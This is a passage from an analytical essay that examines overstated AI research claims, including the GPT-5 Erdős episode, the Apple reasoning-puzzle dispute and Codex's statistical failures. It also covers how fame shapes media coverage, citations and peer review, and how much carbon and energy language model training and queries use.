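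Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him explaining that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, replied that finding these solutions was still valuable because searching the mathematical literature is hard. He was right, and the post would have needed no correction if Weil had described GPT-5 as a useful search tool.

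News coverage can distort a correction as easily as the original boast. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Bloom had said that GPT-5 found references, and Weil had made the false claim of originality. After the SWE-bench audit, *The Benchmark Crisis* (2026), an AI-written article from gentic.news, reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, but that figure was for the 138 problems OpenAI had chosen because a model struggled with them. Reporters also depend heavily on companies for material. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises a 2018 study of British coverage that tied nearly 60% of articles on AI to industry products or announcements.

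### A criticism that went too far

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, about models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They worried that the models had seen problems from ordinary mathematics tests in training, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and had a program check every move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

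"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on puzzles. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both solved none of the hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The paper acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning, but its title suggested a much broader conclusion, and Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether it was "a knockout blow" for language models.

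The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with help from Claude. It pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three have no solution. Apple's experiment was plainly wrong to mark the models as failing these puzzles.

Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers, which is only partly right. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for 13 discs would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But the models were already failing at around ten discs, where the solution would take only about 10,000 tokens. His paper went viral among people who wanted Apple to be wrong, though Lawsen later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

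In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), a team including Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and Manuel Cebrian reran two of Apple's puzzles. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, a model could solve versions with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages. So Apple had found a real limitation in the models' ability to carry out long procedures.

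The step from there to "illusion" is weak. A program that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disc puzzle in only about 36% of attempts, and at 99% it would almost never finish. Small errors at each step can therefore make the score collapse suddenly, just as Schaeffer and colleagues had found with sudden gains. Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that printed the full solution. Whether that counts as solving the puzzle depends on what the puzzle is meant to measure, so Apple's attempt to avoid contamination raised the question of construct validity again.

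### Can a language model replace an expert?

A year later, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, cited the Apple paper to support the statement that language models "cannot reason". Their own experiment is better than that claim. They wanted to test OpenAI's description of its GPT-5 model as like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", and objected that benchmarks usually report how often a model is right, not how badly wrong it can be.

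Perrett and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 competition twenty times. In the competition, teams of statisticians had each written one program to analyse 7,700 datasets. Each dataset recorded some people who had received a treatment and some who had not, and the program had to estimate the treatment's effect. The organisers had invented the outcomes, so they knew the right answers. The entrants' code was never made public, which lowers the risk that Codex had already seen it.

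Three of the 20 programs didn't run. Five others failed catastrophically, and the two worst had a typical error of more than 100 billion standard deviations. For comparison, statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Eight programs were about as accurate as mid-ranked human entries, though their uncertainty estimates were worse. All eight used an existing software package, whereas most of the failures occurred when the model wrote a complicated statistical method from scratch.

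This one counterexample is enough to refute "in anything", but it is less clear how far it weakens the developers' evidence. OpenAI's main evidence is GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals contribute tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers judge the results. Perrett and colleagues give ChatGPT 5.2's score as 74.9%, meaning that its work was at least as good as a human professional's about three-quarters of the time. GDPval covers far more kinds of work than a single statistics contest. But ChatGPT's work was worse than the human's in the remaining quarter, and the score doesn't show how much worse. Perrett and colleagues wanted to fill that gap.

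The comparison was also uneven. Human teams could test and revise their entries before submitting them, and the organisers built half of the "expert" programs afterwards from the best methods. The paper doesn't describe any step in which Codex could run its program on practice data and correct it. An error of 100 billion standard deviations is alarming, but it is also the easiest kind to notice.

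Perrett and colleagues anticipate some of this. They reply that a person who knows how to prompt the model to use the right package is supplying the expertise, and that people don't reliably check what these systems produce. Both replies are fair, and they support the conclusion that Codex 5.2 still needed expert supervision on this task. A newer model might not need it.

Their account of earlier research is less careful and exaggerates some of the evidence. They write that performance "rapidly deteriorates" when researchers keep test questions out of the training data, and cite a study in which Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems. That study found drops of up to 8% for some models and little sign of a problem in the leading ones. They also cite a difficult exam on which leading models got only 10% of questions right. Its makers had removed questions that the models of the time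 could answer, so the low scores are not evidence about contamination of the training data.

### The case for bold claims

Overstatement can bring money and attention. Thais reports that private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the figure for 2013. She borrows the term "novelty trap" for the result, in which funders expect quick returns, so researchers exaggerate how new their work is and play down doubts about safety and reliability. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu admitted breaking the rules of the ImageNet competition by using extra accounts to submit far more attempts than allowed. Scientists have a milder incentive in citations and public attention. James and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Olga Stavrova and colleagues, which found that papers with promotional language in their abstracts attract more of both. This is a correlation, and researchers may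 simply describe better work more warmly.

People in the industry often defend ambitious claims by saying that the claims raise the money needed to fulfill them. Some sociologists of technology partly agree. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup et al., 2006) describes how promises attract investors and the researchers who then do the work. But promises that fail also attract money. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving "almost...a solved problem" in 2015, and companies spent years and large sums on it while its expected arrival kept moving back.

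A better defence is that bold claims prompt people to test them. This works when the claim is specific. Weil's post named a number of problems on a public list, so Bloom could correct it almost at once. Apple published its puzzles in enough detail for others to find the impossible ones within days. Critics have much less to check in the claim "an expert in anything". Testing also takes time. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours. Thais objects that companies leave most of this work to outsiders, who often lack the access they need.

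Some claims that sounded inflated have since come true. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI systems were solving open Erdős problems by the summer of 2026. Even so, anyone who relied on Weil's post in October 2025 would have believed something false about GPT-5. But the later results make it risky to infer a permanent limit from an exaggerated announcement.

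Mathematicians now ask for fuller announcements. In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao complained that companies publicise their successes but not their failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. OpenAI's next large release partly addressed this. It contained 372 results from 4,000 problems the company had put to its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Bloom has also helped to build a test designed to record failures as well as successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each problem. The best system solved 3% of them, and the other four solved none.

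## Does fame decide whose AI research is heard?

Zachary Lipton had complained about whose claims get attention before he co-wrote "Troubling Trends". In March 2017, near the end of his doctorate, he published *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* on his blog, Approximately Correct. He argued that the public had become very interested in machine learning without knowing much about it, which gave impostors an opportunity. In his experience writing for a data science website, articles on deep learning drew about ten times as many readers as other stories.

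Lipton wrote that even companies such as IBM published lists of "AI influencers" made up mostly of people with no discernible contribution to the field. He partly blamed this on a "Paris Hilton effect", in which people become more famous because they are already famous, helped by social media and flattering talks. InfoQ's *AI Misinformation Epidemic* (2017) reports that he also blamed futurists and the press. One reader replied that he was exaggerating the problem, and Lipton had no figures to settle the dispute.

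More recent complaints concern people who clearly have contributed to AI, or who run the companies that sell it. Journalists call Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the "godfather of AI". Roth (2026) objects in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* that reporters said Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI would "shape the future" but never asked whose future was at stake. Fame in AI also has influence in other fields. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* introduces Eric Topol, a prominent cardiologist and self-described superfan of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Topol was delighted that Hassabis had endorsed his book on ageing.

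These complaints combine the claims that fame decides whom journalists quote, which papers researchers cite, and which papers conferences accept. Researchers have tested each claim separately, and the results differ a good deal.

### Whom journalists quote

In the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, J. Scott Brennen and three colleagues studied the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. They found these specialists by searching Google Scholar for people with university email addresses who listed AI or a related subject as their specialty. They then counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each person between 1980 and September 2019.

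| Group | UK news mentions | UK citations | US news mentions | US citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Scholars with industry ties | 56.6% | 15% | 71.9% | 19.3% |

More than half of the scholars in each country had no mentions, although together they held more than half of the citations. The 49 people with industry ties, 16% of the sample, received 64.8% of the mentions. On average, a scholar with industry ties got about eight times as many mentions as one without in the UK, and about eleven times as many in the US. The researchers' statistical model, which also accounted for citations, gender, field and length of career, gave much larger ratios of 34.6 and 20.6 respectively. The researchers warn that these estimates are very uncertain, so the simple averages are probably the safer guide.

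Citations did not predict news mentions in the study, but everyone in the sample was already among the most cited people in the country. An unknown lecturer may still be far less likely to get a call from a reporter. A mention is also not always a quotation. A professor who runs a company's laboratory will appear in news about that company even if no one asks for an expert opinion.

Interviews with British technology journalists help explain the concentration. One said that when broadcasters find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, they stick with that person for too long. Some admitted taking quotations from press releases or other outlets' articles, so one appearance can lead to several more. This resembles the feedback loop Lipton described, although tight deadlines seem to drive it more than admiration for celebrities does.

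Academics are also a minority of the people quoted. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics. Musk was referred to in 12% of all the articles. Nielsen reports similar findings from Canada, where a research team found "very few critical voices" in established news outlets.

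In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. In *Selective Perspectives*, she adds that only 6% came from civil society organisations, and that the newspaper covered Musk and Sam Altman more than anyone else. She also noticed that several articles called industry employees "AI experts", while one called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

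The labels are revealing, but they come from a few examples. The 67% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because much AI news is about companies, and a reporter covering a product launch or a lawsuit has to quote the people involved. Barakat's evidence is most worrying for coverage of what AI systems can do. She found that the newspaper usually asked industry insiders about this and presented academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever they had said.

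Newer figures come from CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for corporate clients. For 2025, CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* attributes 43% of the commentary in 12,000 articles to chief executives. For the first half of 2026, Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, attributes 30% to chief executives, 25% to other senior executives, 22% to regulators and 14% to academics. The fall in the chief executives' share may not be real, because the 30% comes from her chart, while in her summary she writes "almost half". On either count, company executives provide far more of the commentary than academics do.

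Sanchis also reports that Musk had 30% of the attention given to leading voices, Altman 28% and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, 17%. These are shares of the attention paid to the ten chief executives on her list, since they add up to 100%. Amodei had only 4% in 2025, and Sanchis attributes his rise to Anthropic's public clashes with the US government. News can therefore shift attention quickly, which we wouldn't expect from a pure feedback loop.

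Being heard also doesn't guarantee being believed. In a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, Sanchis found that respondents trusted academics most when forming opinions about AI, ahead of chief executives. The first claim is still largely right, because a few people dominate AI news, and working for or running a company goes with far more coverage than a strong research record does.

### Which papers researchers cite

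AI conferences now accept thousands of papers a year, more than anyone can read, so many researchers rely on people who pick out interesting ones on social media. In *Tweets to Citations*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two of the best-known curators on X (formerly Twitter), an account called AK and the researcher Aran Komatsuzaki.

For each paper that either curator had shared, they chose a comparison paper that neither had shared. The two papers had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, and have similar numbers of authors. Their authors also had to be similarly prominent, as measured by citations and h-index. A person's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. Among the papers that met these conditions, a program picked the closest match in topic by comparing titles and abstracts.

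Weissburg and colleagues were able to match 6,890 papers shared by AK, which had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for the papers they were matched with. For the 955 papers shared by Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The curators might have chosen better work, so the researchers also compared conference review scores. Only 939 pairs had public scores, and the researchers found no significant difference between the shared papers and their matches.

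They then tried to estimate how much of the gap the sharing had caused. Shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to land in the top half for citations, and 9 points more likely to land in the top tenth. A post on X should not change a paper's review scores, so a similar gap in those scores would point to another difference between the groups. Subtracting the gap in review scores made the estimated effects smaller, but they stayed above zero.

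This method works only if review scores capture what makes a paper worth citing, and they capture rather little of it. In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) compared review scores with later citation rates at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. Among papers accepted in the ordinary category, the correlation was only 0.17, where 1 would mean that scores and citations ranked the papers identically. A curator with a good eye for useful methods could therefore choose papers that would have done well anyway, and matching on review scores would not account for this. Weissburg and colleagues also acknowledge two randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, though the accounts Weissburg's team studied have many more followers than those in the trials.

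This result concerns the curator's fame. Because the paired papers had similarly prominent authors, it doesn't show that famous authors get more citations than their work deserves. A curator could even help an unknown author, which is part of the same team's defence of curators in the published version, *Position* (2024), whose title reads: "AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process". They compare curators to journalists and say that someone has to sort through the flood of papers. AK's selection was fairly broad, since the author he shared most often appeared on 85 of 9,171 papers. But both curators favoured work from American institutions, and Weissburg and colleagues warn against relying on so few people.

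A randomised experiment avoids the problem of unmeasured differences in quality. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, asked AI agents to choose papers from the titles and abstracts of 114 economics articles. Groups whose agents could see what earlier members had picked chose 73 different papers in total, compared with 90 for groups whose agents chose independently. In a second experiment, he gave randomly selected papers five initial picks, which raised the rate at which later agents chose them by 45.55 percentage points. Because the papers were selected at random, merit can't explain the increase. Human researchers may be less easily influenced, but scientists increasingly use AI systems to search the literature, and those systems could make popular papers even more popular.

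Other evidence suggests that citations partly reflect quality. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) studied authors' rankings of their own conference submissions. The papers ranked highest received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked lowest. Because authors ranked only their own papers, fame can't easily explain this gap, though authors may promote their favourites harder. *GitScholar* (2026) found that early reactions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, predicted later citations about as well as the authors' reputations did. Some of those reactions presumably come from people who tried the code, but others may come from people who reacted because others had.

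Money may matter as well as fame, since *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a citation advantage for papers funded by large technology companies. There is fairly good evidence that attention attracts more attention, but it is much less certain how much of a famous researcher's citation count comes from fame.

### Which papers conferences accept

Most major AI conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. In November 2025, a fault in OpenReview, the website that many of these conferences use, exposed those names, and some researchers responded by calling for fully open review. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, asked how that would affect authors without a reputation.

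They used a simple model. Let π be an author's reputation, π̄ the average reputation of everyone who submits, and γ the number of points that reviewers add for each unit of reputation they can see. A reviewer who doesn't know the author treats the paper as if it came from an average one and adds γπ̄. A reviewer who does know adds γπ. Revealing the name therefore changes the score by

γπ − γπ̄ = γ(π − π̄).

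Under this model, open review takes points from authors with average or below-average reputations and gives them to authors with above-average ones.

Zhao and colleagues estimated γ from 18,789 submissions to ICLR 2026, which reviewers scored from 0 to 10. ICLR reviews papers blind but lets authors post them online beforehand, so reviewers can look up who wrote them. They treated papers posted before review began as open, and papers not posted until after the decisions as blind. They measured reputation by sorting universities and companies into ten tiers of prestige.

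They averaged the tiers of each paper's authors and found that scores rose by 0.050 points per tier for blind papers and 0.071 for open ones. Higher-tier authors may write better papers, which could explain why scores rose in both groups. The extra rise for open papers, γ, is 0.071 − 0.050 = 0.021 points per tier. Over the nine steps from the bottom tier to the top, this adds up to about 0.19 points. If the average author were in the middle, visibility would raise top-tier scores by about 0.095 points and lower bottom-tier scores by the same amount.

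This is a small part of the gap between the tiers. Among the open papers, the top and bottom tiers differ by about 0.64 points, of which 0.45 also appears among the blind papers. Some of that 0.45 may reflect fame, if reviewers guess who wrote a paper from its topic or references. The estimate of γ depends on how one measures a team's reputation. Using only the most prestigious author gives 0.015, and using only the first author gives 0.007, which chance could easily produce.

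A small advantage can still decide borderline cases. Among open papers, one extra tier of reputation, measured by the most prestigious author, raised the probability of an average score of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points. It made almost no difference for bad or excellent papers.

The main weakness is that authors choose whether to post early, and those who did came from more prestigious institutions on average. If researchers at famous laboratories also tend to post their strongest work, scores in the open group would rise more steeply with prestige even if no reviewer looked up a name. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound. But it could also be too low, because many reviewers of "open" papers probably never looked for the authors. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of five years of ICLR, in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that early posting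 had only a small effect on acceptance, and that the effect was similar for high- and low-reputation authors.

To hold quality fixed, Zhao and colleagues had five AI models score 600 of the submissions. Each model scored the same paper with no author information, and then with a line describing the author as little known, mid-career or a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Four models scored papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a senior researcher than when the author was described as little known, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

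This shows that most of these models respond to reputation, which matters because some reviewers now use AI to write their reports. It is weaker evidence about people, partly because a sentence stating that someone has 100,000 citations is much harder to overlook than a name on a preprint. Earlier randomised trials, which Zhao and colleagues mention, are better evidence of human bias. Reviewers in those trials favoured well-known authors when they could see who had written the paper, though each trial covered only a few hundred papers.

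The 2020 study by Tran and colleagues found bias at a different stage, the final decision. At ICLR from 2017 to 2020, a university's rank had no meaningful link to the scores reviewers gave its papers. But area chairs, the senior researchers who make the final decisions, were more likely to accept a paper from a top-ten university than one with the same average score from elsewhere. The advantage was equivalent to about 0.15 points of reviewer score. A last author (usually the head of the laboratory) with an average reputation gave a paper an advantage of about 0.16 points, and one with a top reputation gave it 0.29. ICLR has since changed its scoring scale, so these points are not quite the same size as those in the 2026 study.

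Some of Tran and colleagues' more dramatic results need caution. Papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell gained 0.67 points if they were online during review, while papers from other universities gained nothing measurable. But the researchers chose those three because they had already shown the largest advantages in the same data, which tends to exaggerate an effect. They also say the advantage for top-ten universities remained significant after they allowed for the last author's reputation, but the p-value in their table is 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05. Company names did not reliably help papers. Google and DeepMind papers had no advantage, even though 26 of the 115 area chairs in 2020 worked there, and Microsoft papers had a half-point penalty.

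Luck matters more than fame for a single paper. Tran and colleagues estimated that reviewers' scores for the same paper typically varied by about 1.7 points. An average of three scores would still vary by about one point, several times the advantage of a famous author. In their simulation, only 66% of the papers accepted in 2020 would have been accepted again with new reviewers. Over a career, though, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, while a famous author's small advantage adds up.

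### Fame, merit and credit

Hinton is the obvious example of fame that followed good work. The National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) reports that he worked on neural networks for decades while many colleagues thought them a dead end. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built the image-recognition network AlexNet, which broke records in the field. Google then bought the company they had formed around it. His celebrity now gives his warnings about AI a large audience, but he did the work that earned it long before most people had heard of him.

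That order of events also supports a reply to the figures on news coverage. The Reuters Institute's researchers point out that companies may hire academics who are already prominent, so industry ties could result from fame instead of causing it. One journalist told them that DeepMind had "bought up everybody". Counting each scholar's mentions before and after joining a company would help separate the two explanations, but the study pooled nearly 40 years of coverage. Probably both are true, since companies recruit well-known people and then promote them through large press offices.

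Even deserved fame can distort credit. After Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, a commentary in Fortune (2024) called his recognition deserved but argued that it overshadowed Paul Werbos, whose 1974 doctoral thesis was an important step towards modern neural networks, and Shun'ichi Amari, who had published a model of adaptive learning in 1972. The commentary attributed this to the myth of the lone genius. But a prize can name only a few people, and inventing an idea is a different achievement from showing that it works. The stronger complaint is that, after the prize, people who know only the winners' names credit them with the whole field.

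Brookings' *Recognizing the unhidden figures in AI* criticises a 2023 New York Times guide to the people behind the AI movement, which included Musk, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but no women. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told Fortune in *Godmother of AI wants everyone to have a place* (2024) that she cringed when people called her the "godmother of AI". She accepted the title because men are so often called founding fathers, and she thought women who refused such names would have no voice. In the Reuters Institute's sample, women made up 6% of the most cited scholars and received 6.7% of the mentions, so most of the imbalance in mentions was already present among the most cited scholars.

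People who share others' work with a large following may also have good judgement. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers and more citations tended to tweet about papers with higher impact. Their tweets may have caused some of that impact, so the finding supports the case for merit but doesn't prove it.

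Critics of AI hype have become celebrities too. *Time* magazine named Timnit Gebru one of the 100 most influential people of 2022, and Gary Marcus testified beside Altman at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Google's attempt to stop "Stochastic Parrots" probably brought the paper many more readers, and those readers remember the parrot metaphor much better than the argument about documentation debt.

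Neither the critics' fame nor Hinton's prize shows whether their arguments are right. But the habits that favour chief executives can also favour well-known critics. A reporter who needs a sceptical quotation by the end of the day has good reason to call someone who has supplied one before. It is then easy to miss less famous critics with narrower objections, such as Yoav Goldberg, who pointed out that small models can do harm too.

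## How large is the environmental cost of language models?

The best-known carbon estimate in "Stochastic Parrots", taken from earlier work, was 88 times too high. But the Google researchers who corrected it also calculated a figure for training GPT-3 that was almost twice as large as the mistaken one.

### How to calculate a footprint

Researchers usually work out how much electricity a model used, and then how much carbon dioxide power stations released in generating it. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give two formulas for training:

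electricity (kWh) = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions (tonnes) = electricity (kWh) × carbon intensity of the grid (kg per kWh) ÷ 1,000.

PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.10 means cooling and other overheads add 10% to the computers' electricity use. The emissions include other greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

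For GPT-3, the calculation assumes 10,000 processors running for about 14.8 days at 330 watts each, plus 10% for cooling and other data center overhead, which comes to about 1,287,000 kWh. At the US average of 0.429 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh, training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tonnes, as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York.

This covers only the final training run. Inference, which is running the model to answer users' questions, also uses electricity. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference already made up 80–90% of machine learning work in 2019, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that it now accounts for the vast majority of AI's energy use. The formulas also leave out emissions from manufacturing the chips and servers.

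### The dispute over 284 tonnes

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from developing several language-processing models. Their highest estimate was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, fuel included. That estimate was for a neural architecture search that Google researchers had run, which produced a design they called the Evolved Transformer. In this kind of search, a program trains thousands of variations on a network to find a better one. "Stochastic Parrots" repeated the figure in 2021.

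Strubell and colleagues had to reconstruct the search from Google's paper, which reported that the search took 979 million training steps. They assumed that every step used a full-size network, and calculated what the search would have emitted on Nvidia processors in an average data centre.

Patterson's team, which included the researchers who had run the search, replied that it had used a smaller network and an eighth as much data at each step, to save time and money. It had also run on Google's own processors (TPUs) in an unusually efficient data centre. They put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes. The table shows where the two calculations differ.

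| Assumption | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors needed for each step | 8 | 1 | 8.00 times |
| Hours per step on an Nvidia P100 | 0.00028 | 0.00012 | 2.33 times |
| Processor used | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2, which does more work per watt | 3.28 times |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.44 times |
| Grid, kg per kWh | 0.433 | 0.431 | 1.00 times |

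The factors in the last column multiply to 88. The first two rows account for a factor of 18.7, which comes from the misunderstanding about the size of the task. The processor and PUE rows reflect Google's better equipment. An organisation that ran the same search on Nvidia chips in an average American data centre would have emitted about 15 tonnes, so the estimate was far too high even for a typical organisation.

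Strubell and colleagues had to guess partly because Google had not published how much power its TPUs drew. They left the TPU emissions blank in their table and based their estimate on Nvidia chips instead. Patterson and colleagues accepted that the details needed for an accurate estimate were "scattered in several subsections" of Google's paper. They recommended, much as "Stochastic Parrots" had, that researchers publish their own energy use.

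News reports made the error worse by presenting the emissions from the search for a model design as the emissions from training one model. Developers can reuse such a design. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer, the design the search found, to train a single chatbot, Meena, cut emissions by about 48 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted.

The critics were badly wrong about this number, but their general concern was still valid after it was corrected. Within two years of Strubell's paper, one training run had emitted 552 tonnes. Strubell and colleagues also reported a less famous result, based on firmer evidence: the complete logs of a language-analysis program that Strubell had helped develop. Training the program once emitted an estimated 39 pounds. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs and emitted about 78,000 pounds, or 2,000 times as much.

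Patterson and colleagues agree that counting only the final training run leaves out exploratory experiments. They suspect that the ratio of exploratory to final computation is much lower for very large models, which developers can't afford to train repeatedly. In one project they mention, the exploratory work used about as much computation as the final run.

Their measurements also support Yoav Goldberg's point that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its energy use. Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion parameters, used a seventh as much electricity in training as GPT-3, with 175 billion, because it activated only 0.1% of its parameters for each token.

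A year later, the Google team argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted the best available practices. Outsiders cannot easily check this forecast because companies publish little about the energy they use for training. Google left training out of the detailed study it published in 2025.

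### What one question to a chatbot uses

That study, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. A television uses that much in about nine seconds. The AI processors used 0.14 Wh, and the memory and ordinary processors around them used 0.06 Wh. Machines kept idle for surges in demand added 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads added another 0.02 Wh.

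These details matter because researchers count different things. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI processors in Google's most efficient data centres, their figure fell to 0.10 Wh. They also compared their results with disclosures from OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

| Company and task | Energy | Emissions | Water | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL | Servers, idle machines and overheads; emissions also include making the hardware |
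| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | not given | 0.3 mL | Not stated |
| Mistral, answer of 400 tokens | not given | 1.14 g | 45 mL | Life-cycle assessment |

A life-cycle assessment normally counts a product's effects from manufacture onwards, which may explain part of the gap between Mistral's figures and Google's.

Outside estimates once varied widely. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use and adjusted them, as far as possible, to cover the same parts of the system. The 33 estimates for a short chatbot answer ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The lowest was for a small open-weight model, and the highest was a 2023 estimate based on early assumptions about ChatGPT. The five estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a similar large service, were between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Two of these came from the companies and three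 from separate groups of modellers, so the companies' figures are probably about right for a short answer.

The older, higher estimates may have been reasonable when researchers made them. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, mostly through better models. This implies that the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 Wh, more than twice the 2023 estimate for ChatGPT.

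### Medians, water and purchased electricity

Critics object to using a median because it does not show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models rather than measuring each prompt separately. It then ranked the models by that average and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt.

Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model that averages 0.2 Wh per prompt and 40% go to a large one that averages 3 Wh. Google's method, which reports a median, would give 0.2 Wh, but the average over all prompts would be 1.32 Wh. Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user's question but wrong for estimating total energy use, which includes those demanding prompts. Such a median can also fall sharply when a company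 moves ordinary questions to a smaller model, even if the large models use as much energy as before.

Google's water figure covers only the water its data centres consume on site, mainly by evaporation during cooling. In *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, Mukherjee (2026) reports researchers' objection that the real figure is far higher if it includes the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. The objection is sound, since a data centre that buys its power still causes that water use. But Google has the most direct control over its on-site water use, so it makes sense to report both figures.

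The emissions estimate depends even more on accounting. Google used its 2024 market-based figure of 94 g of carbon dioxide per kWh, which credits the company for the clean electricity it buys under contract. The location-based figure, which reflects the power stations on the local grids, was 345 g. At that rate, the electricity for the median prompt would emit about 0.083 g. Adding the 0.010 g that Google attributes mainly to making the hardware gives about 0.093 g, nearly three times the published total.

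Patterson and colleagues explain that the usual rules let a company offset electricity it uses in Georgia in July by buying clean electricity generated in Montana in November. Google has said it wants to match its use with clean electricity hour by hour on the same local grid by 2030, which would be a much stronger standard.

Strubell and colleagues had already objected in 2019 that renewable electricity is limited, and that electricity used to train a network could instead heat a family's home. The Google team answered that the supply isn't fixed, because long-term contracts with companies like Google pay for new wind and solar farms. This is a good reply if the farms would not have been built otherwise, but if they would have been, the purchase only changes who gets credit for them. Google does publish both figures, so readers can redo the calculation.

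Even at three times the published figure, a text prompt would emit only 0.093 g, so it would take more than 10,000 prompts to emit a kilogram.

### Reasoning models and agents

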